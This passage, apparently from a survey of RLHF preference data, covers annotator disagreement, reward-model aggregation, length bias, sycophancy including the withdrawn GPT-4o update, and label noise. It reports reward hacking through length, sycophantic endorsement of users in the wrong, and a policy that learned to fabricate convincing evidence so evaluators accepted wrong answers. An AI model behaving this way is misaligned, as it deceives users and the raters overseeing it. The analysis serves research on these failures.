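
Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad response, probably record stable preferences. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that 61% of MultiPref pairs and 76% of HelpSteer2 pairs did not diverge by their definition. The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms consists of scores for single items rather than comparisons. In a direct comparison, an annotator who is feeling generous that day will be generous to both responses and may still choose the same one.

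Some types of label also do more harm than others. If annotators choose at random between two greetings, their labels roughly cancel out and the reward model learns to score the greetings equally, which is probably right. A constructed preference is more of a problem if the same wording sways many annotators in the same direction, because the reward model can then learn to respond to the wording. The argument is strongest for contested questions of value and harm, and weaker for the ordinary comparisons that make up much of a preference dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

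A basic check of annotators' consistency is cheap. Repeating 5% of items in a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each annotator would need to see 15 to 20 repeated items for a reliable estimate of their consistency. A full validation, with rewordings and tests across groups, would add 50% or more to the cost.

### How reward models treat a split vote

Developers who collect several labels for a pair often keep only the majority choice. A vote of three to one then becomes the same training example as a vote of four to none. If they instead train on every label separately, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of votes. A 60–40 split should then give a score gap of about 0.4, and an even split a gap of 0.

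To test whether reward models behave this way, Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared score gaps on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained on pooled labels, predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. The gap between its scores for the two responses averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. On diverging pairs the gap was 1.22. On the most contested pairs, where each response had strong supporters, it was 1.34, almost as large as when annotators agreed.

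They also used AUROC to measure how well a small score gap identifies a contested pair. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Every reward model with a single score did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.40 to 0.49, including two large public models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

Training on all the labels did not help. On MultiPref it lowered the Bradley-Terry model's average confidence both for agreed pairs, from 79% to 67%, and for ties, from 66% to 58%. One likely reason is that the reward model scores new pairs using features such as length. If most annotators prefer detail, it will give the more detailed response a higher score even where opinions on detail are divided.

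LLM judges have the same weakness. A judge given a widely used prompt picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and in 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. When annotators disagreed over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A model designed to refuse whenever some users would find compliance unsafe will therefore lose points in such an evaluation.

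### Why the majority's choice can lose

Even with unlimited data and perfectly reliable annotators, giving each response a single score can produce a surprising ranking. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses to a prompt as A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them as B, C, A. A wins its direct comparisons with both B and C by 60% to 40%, while all annotators prefer B to C.

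Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each of the three pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model. The best fit gives B the highest score, with A 0.31 lower and C 1.55 lower.

| Comparison | Actual share of votes | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the winner of the first comparison wrong because three scores cannot reproduce all three results. Each label changes the scores in proportion to the model's error, and training settles when the changes to each response's score cancel out. Each response's predicted shares then add up to the same total as its actual shares, which is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted share against every opponent, so the scores must follow the order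 of these totals, with B above A.

Each total is a Borda count, from a voting rule in which a response earns a point from a voter for every other response that the voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that reward learning from pooled comparisons follows this rule in general. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the theorem for unlimited data and no regularisation. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Ernst Zermelo had already found the connection, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, but they assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the votes. The newer theorem also covers populations, like the one above, that no such model describes.

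The result depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A ranks first. A also ranks first if the developer leaves out C, although every annotator thinks C is worse than B. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

Optimisation can then turn a small gap into a large one. Suppose the starting policy writes each of the three responses equally often. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the optimised policy writes B 51% of the time and A 38%. With β = 0.1, it writes B 95% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer A.

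Whether B is the wrong answer is debatable. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last, and a committee might well settle on B. The labels alone cannot resolve this, because they don't record how much each person would gain or lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that when each user's choices follow a different Bradley-Terry model, pooled comparisons may not reveal which response has the highest average value. Suppose 60% of users value A 3 points above B, and 40% value B 10 points above A. On average, B is worth 2.2 points more. But users with a 3-point preference already pick their favorite 95% of the time, and a 10-point preference can only raise that to almost 100%. A therefore wins 57% of comparisons and gets the higher score.

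Comparisons can also hide that several responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three participants. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. One example in the paper is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

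The 79% is weaker evidence of shared standards than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The study does show that people readily accept more than one answer when the form allows it. A reward model can represent this by giving two responses similar high scores, but training on labels that record only the preferred response does little to encourage this.

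### Reward models that represent disagreement

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, it predicts a mean and a variance, and the difference between two responses' scores follows a normal distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one beyond 1.5 as a strong preference, and anything in between as a slight preference. Training matches the predicted shares of these three outcomes to the annotators' labels.

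A reward model that represents the spread of scores as well as the mean can distinguish two situations that an ordinary reward model treats as identical. Suppose two responses have the same mean score. If the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will strongly prefer one response or the other.

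On MultiPref, the distributional model raised the AUROC for contested pairs to 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, and predicted individual labels equally well. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicted the full spread of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648. Both are improvements, but even the second model ranks an agreed pair as more contested than a contested one about 35% of the time. The method needs several labels for each training pair, which multiplies the cost of annotation. It also measures only how much labels vary, so if many annotators scored a greeting as erratically as the one in PRISM did, the model would classify greetings as controversial.

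The developer must still decide what to do with contested examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing them or handling them separately during training. They also used their model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. Of the 50 prompts their model ranked most divisive, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured compliance every time.

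Group-aware methods try to identify the camps behind a split vote. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first proved that a single reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They then trained several reward models with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group each label belongs to and refitting each group's model. The policy maximises the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

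maximise over π: the minimum over groups k of the average of r_k(x, y), with a KL penalty as before.

In the example with three responses, suppose each person's first choice is worth 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0. A policy that always writes A gives the smaller group 0 points. If we ignore the KL penalty, the max-min policy writes A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which gives both groups an average of 1.33 points.

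This solution assumes that different groups' scores are directly comparable. A group's labels fix only the differences between its scores, so adding 1 point to all the smaller group's scores would contradict none of its labels, but the max-min policy would then write A two thirds of the time. The preference data don't determine how to compare one group's scores with another's, so someone has to decide. The objective also ignores group size, so a group of 1% has as much influence as one of 40%. If that 1% consists of careless annotators, the policy lowers quality for everyone else to fit noisy labels.

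Finding the groups is difficult too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the types of annotator in a mixed population requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Suppose half the annotators rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank B over C over A and the other half rank those in reverse, so the pooled pairwise results are identical for the two populations. A developer can tell them apart by asking annotators to rank all three responses, but each judgement then takes more work.

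Chakraborty and colleagues reported good results with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. But Zhang and colleagues note that this and other early work on diverse preferences simulated the disagreements, using features and group sizes the researchers chose. Real annotators may not fall into such clear groups. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine policies after training, also describes MaxMin-RLHF as having notable practical limitations.

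Personal reward models predict what each individual will prefer. They suit differences over length, format and tone, where one user's preference need not affect anyone else. On PluriHarms, personalisation significantly improved predictions of people's harm ratings, although much of the variation remained unexplained. Predicting what someone considers harmful does not establish that a model should follow that person's judgement, because other people may suffer the harm.

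The main practical difficulty with personal models is that they need a lot of data from each person. If a user picks the longer response in 12 of 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for that user's true rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so even a simple preference for longer responses remains uncertain. Using data from similar users reduces the number of labels needed, but brings back some of the pooling that personal models are meant to avoid. If the user's answers change with the wording of the question, more labels will not reveal a fixed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend checking that annotators' preferences are stable before modeling each one.

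## What raters reward besides quality

Annotators can agree with each other and still give misleading labels. If most of them prefer long answers, or answers that take the user's side, their labels reflect that preference as well as their judgement of quality.

Adding annotators reduces the effect of random errors on a majority vote, but makes the vote more likely to reflect a bias they share. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two responses. A majority vote of 101 annotators then picks it 98% of the time. If each annotator instead has a 60% chance of choosing the worse response because it is longer, the majority picks that response 98% of the time.

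The reward model cannot correct this by itself. Suppose annotators' choices depend on quality, q, and on length, ℓ:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(q(a) − q(b) + c × (ℓ(a) − ℓ(b))).

With unlimited labels, a Bradley-Terry model recovers the score q + cℓ (quality plus c for each token of length), up to a constant for each prompt. Unbiased annotators would produce the same labels if each extra token made an answer better by c. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the dataset. A developer who wants to remove the bias therefore needs other evidence of what makes an answer good.

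Training the policy then increases this bias. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses to a prompt 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.23. If the starting policy produces each response half the time and β = 0.1, the optimised policy produces the longer one 91% of the time. Random errors don't have this effect on average, because they favour each response equally often.

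### From a slight preference to longer answers

The 55.7% comes from WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD to study the effect of length at each stage of training. In the Stack Exchange data, upvotes determined which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, with instructions to make one of them worse.

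| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score, within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per response before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens per response after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward increase not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

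For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, responses of the same length scored hardly any better after training, so nearly all the increase came from longer responses. The Stack Exchange policy could not lengthen its answers as much because they were already close to the length limit.

The reward models relied on length far more than the small imbalance in the labels would suggest. Singhal and colleagues found that, throughout training, the models gave close to even odds on most pairs. When a model was confident, it usually scored the longer response higher, including in most of its confident errors. Length is easy to detect and predicts the labels slightly better than chance, while differences in quality are much harder to learn.

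Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward for reaching a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting policy to the fine-tuned model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Any preference the judges had for length doesn't fully explain this result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the fine-tuned model won only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those responses were longer than the ones from the length-trained policy. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

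Some of what looks like a length bias may be a preference for detail. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. It also notes that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate. An annotator who can't check an answer may take its length as a sign of effort or knowledge.

### Length in newer models

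Training against a reward model can still make responses much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B this way with GRPO, a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each relative to the others. Average response length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales rewards to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra length was therefore not needed for the improvement.

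Some growth in response length comes from the training algorithm rather than from annotators. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones, even when the rewards are verifiable. In its original form, GRPO divides the correction for each response by the number of tokens in it, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets one tenth as much correction per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens.

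The length bias of reward models has also become less uniform. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. An older model based on DeBERTa did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One from AllenAI scored the correct solution higher 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose.

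The researchers then suppressed the length signal inside each reward model. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose to 75.5%, and its accuracy on concise ones barely changed. The DeBERTa model fell to about 46% on both, slightly worse than guessing, so its success with verbose solutions had depended on their length. Penalizing padding is reasonable unless it makes a reward model score a wrong answer above a correct one.

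Length also affects process reward models, which score each reasoning step separately. *CoLD* (2025) proposes subtracting from each step's score both a penalty proportional to the step's length and a learned estimate of how much of the score comes from redundant phrasing. It includes the length penalty partly because the learned estimate can become unreliable on unusually long steps.

### Controlling for length

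Length-controlled evaluation tries to estimate how two models would compare if their answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, a 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4, so if length accounts for all of that, the corrected win rate is 50%.

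The correction can discount real merit when a longer answer wins because it adds information. It also leaves the training signal unchanged, so a developer who wants shorter answers has to change the reward too.

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. The model has two output layers, called heads, and training fits the sum of their scores to the preference labels. Extra loss terms push one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other head's score. The method needs no new labels, but it discounts everything that correlates with length, including useful detail.

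Singhal and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of discarding pairs until the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy wrote shorter answers than the fine-tuned model and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, so the model had learned little apart from length.

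A correction for length bias can also appear to work on a dataset but fail during training. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length across a pool of responses and subtracts that trend. Over five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models came to favour shorter answers, and for three of them the new correlation was stronger than the old one. Policy training depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so the drop in the pooled correlation did not show that the correction would work in training.

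Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. With the largest penalty, responses averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 with no penalty. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

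Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers suggest that hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to score answers without hedging as more confident. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

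Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far. The same corrected reward model can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on which responses the starting policy tends to produce. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and measuring its length, confidence and sycophancy as well as its accuracy. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all the evidence needed.

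Length is connected to sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user excessively. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A preference for brevity could therefore favour endorsement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

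### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined whether preference data encourages sycophancy. The researchers used a language model to describe how the responses in existing preference pairs differed, then tested which differences predicted the annotators' choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. Both people and reward models also sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. As with length, a reward model trained on such labels learns to score agreement as part of quality.

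Later work extended the research from factual claims to personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. For statements describing harmful actions, such as deception, the rate was 47%.

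On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. Both differences appear to be in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was 0% by design and a relative increase over zero is undefined. The rates exclude responses that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action, which left the median model with only 885 responses to the 3,027 general-advice questions.

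The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which most people would think them wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points higher on a 7-point scale of how right they were, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

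Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, the result that matters most for preference data. People who only imagined the conflict showed the same preference, and their position is much like that of an annotator judging a reply to someone else. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply changed how much the replies influenced their judgements.

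Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because they found that participants often read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings for endorsement may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of praise. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to avoid criticism in either case. But the study did not trace the 11 models' behaviour to their training data.

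### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI, a change to the training signal probably made an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

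In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and gave no results from removing the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

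Before release, the update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Like the new reward signal, the A/B test measured whether users liked the responses, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users like.

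OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let some users try certain updates early. It planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily in training. That would help if flattered users eventually become dissatisfied, but how often users return is not a safe measure of satisfaction. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants who had received sycophantic replies were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

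### Errors that raters miss

Annotators who want correct answers may still reward wrong ones because they don't notice the errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to notice. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with Python experience for the second, and paid them more for correct decisions.

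For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to user votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose.

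| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers. The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazier. After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.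 The program written by the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluators' first one.

Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the original code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the story, so they could only score how convincing an argument sounded. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, but their paper had not mentioned these restrictions.

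Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and let the policy reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept Llama 3.1 but withheld part of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but the decline in the original experiment must have had an additional cause.

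They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. The original evaluators did accept more wrong outputs after training, so the study still shows that people can miss the errors of a model whose reward depends on how its answers look. It does not establish how often RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model receive the information they need.

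## How wrong labels affect training, and how training can correct for them

Label noise means labels that differ from the judgement the data is meant to record. It includes the shared biases described above and random mistakes, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. Random mistakes are easier to analyse, and most proposed corrections assume that errors are random.

### What random flips do to the scores

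Suppose annotators truly prefer response a to response b with probability p, and mistakes then swap each label with probability ε, whatever the pair. The dataset shows a as the chosen response with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is the same as p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5).

As long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, every preference keeps its direction but moves closer to an even split. With a flip rate of 20%, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as 74%. A reward model fitted to unlimited data reproduces the 74%, so the gap between the two responses' scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

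| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | Score gap without flips | Score gap with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 80% | no limit | 1.39 |

Large gaps shrink the most, so the gaps no longer add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. For example, if the gap between responses A and B is 1.05 and the gap between B and C is also 1.05, the model implies that A is preferred to C 89% of the time, but no preference in the flipped data can exceed 80%. The reward model therefore cannot fit all the comparisons exactly. If the dataset compares every pair equally often, the reward model still ranks the responses in the same order, because the flips pull all the Borda counts towards the same value.

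With unlimited data, the flipped labels would do little damage to the policy. Suppose the starting policy writes two responses equally often, and correct labels would favor one of them 90% of the time. If β = 0.1, the policy trained on data with some labels flipped writes the worse response only about once in 35,000 times.

Wrong labels mainly increase the amount of data the developer needs. Telling a 60% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 100 labels. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the preference appears as 56%, and the same confidence takes about 280 labels. If 40% are flipped, it appears as 52% and takes 2,500. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the data needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

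| Flip rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed, relative to clean labels | 1.6× | 2.8× | 6.3× | 25× | 100× |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. The proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes that the starting policy's responses are varied enough to show what annotators care about. It gives a sufficient amount of data, so a real model may need less.

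Flips in the test labels also lower measured accuracy. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a reward model with 75% accuracy scores about 65%, and a perfect one scores about 80%. Comparisons between reward models remain valid on average, because every score moves towards 50% by the same proportion.

### Experiments with added noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect in a setting where they controlled the true preferences. They trained T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, on real comparisons and treated its scores as the gold reward, meaning the true measure of quality. The policy was T5-Large, with 770 million parameters. It wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs and labelled with the gold model. They then added one of three kinds of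 noise:

- Random noise swapped each label with a fixed probability.
- Stochastic noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so errors were more common when two responses had similar gold scores.
- Gaussian noise added a random error to each gold score before comparing them, as an imperfect reward model might.

They trained the policy with DPO and used the gold model to compare the policy's responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise and did harm at 50%. This pattern fits the calculation above, in which the amount of data needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply as noise increases.

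Gao and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which restricts how closely the policy can fit the data, did not help. A larger β sometimes made the results worse, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly made them worse. A likely reason is that both restrict learning from correct labels as much as from wrong ones.

The noise rates in this experiment include more than mistakes, because Gao and colleagues counted a label as noise whenever it contradicted the gold model, even if the two responses had almost the same score. Their settings imply that an annotator who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly would produce 20–25% "noise" on the summarisation task and 25–30% on the dialogue task. A dataset could therefore have a substantial noise rate by this definition and still match the reward model's loss assumptions exactly.

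Performance declined less steeply in later experiments with larger models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-5 as the judge, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate over the starting model by 5.0 to 8.5 points. Raising the share to 40% lowered it by another 8.5 to 10.9 points. The data already contained errors before these flips, so the rates are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, the total error rates would be 35% and 45%.

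Reward models showed a similar pattern, but the smaller one could become useless. Wang and colleagues tested them with best-of-n, in which the reward model picks the best of several responses, here 20 from the starting model. When 40% of the labels in the HH data were flipped, the Qwen reward model's picks won only 43.9% of comparisons with the starting model's ordinary responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder loss for an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer2. When half the training labels were arbitrary, its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better response, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Arbitrary labels are often right by chance, so the equivalent flip rate is well below 50%.

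Gao and colleagues found that the three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate, but none of them favoured a particular feature of the responses. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on length, using Pythia-2.8B and the HH data. It measures how often DPO's implicit score was higher for the chosen response. This was 63.3% without added flips, 62.3% with 10% random flips, and 51.7% with 10% length-dependent flips, which is barely better than guessing. Even 40% random flips did less damage than 10% length-dependent flips. A single noise rate for a whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless the errors are random.

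### How noisy real datasets are

Researchers often write that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy, a range that Gao and colleagues gave and Wang and colleagues repeat. The range is based on rates of disagreement with some reference, including 19–37% for people's judgements on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, and 21–37% for reward models on several datasets. When a reward model disagrees with a human label, either could be wrong, or the two responses could be equally good.

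In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated noise rates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labelled items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
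| HH | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit comments) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These rates are not comparable, because the labels mean different things. Each item was a single response labelled good or bad. PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain ratings of individual responses, which Pan and colleagues split at a threshold (the mean according to their main text, the median according to their appendix). HH and SHP contain comparisons, and the appendix does not explain how these became single items. The number of HH items is almost exactly twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues report for Anthropic's data, so Pan and colleagues probably split each pair, labelling the chosen response good and the rejected one bad.

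If each response was labelled "good" or "bad" without reference to the one it was compared with, many flagged labels may be correct. An excellent response that lost to a slightly better one is labelled "bad", and a model that recognises its quality will contradict the label. Suppose annotators never make mistakes, all responses come from the same range of quality, and a model measures each one's quality perfectly. Its best guess is that above-average responses won their comparisons and below-average ones lost. This is right only 75% of the time, so the model contradicts a quarter of the labels even though they are all correct. If some prompts also attract better responses than others, the share of labels it contradicts moves closer to 50%. Cleanlab is more selective because it flags only confident contradictions, but its high rates for HH and SHP may largely be due to leaving out the comparison.

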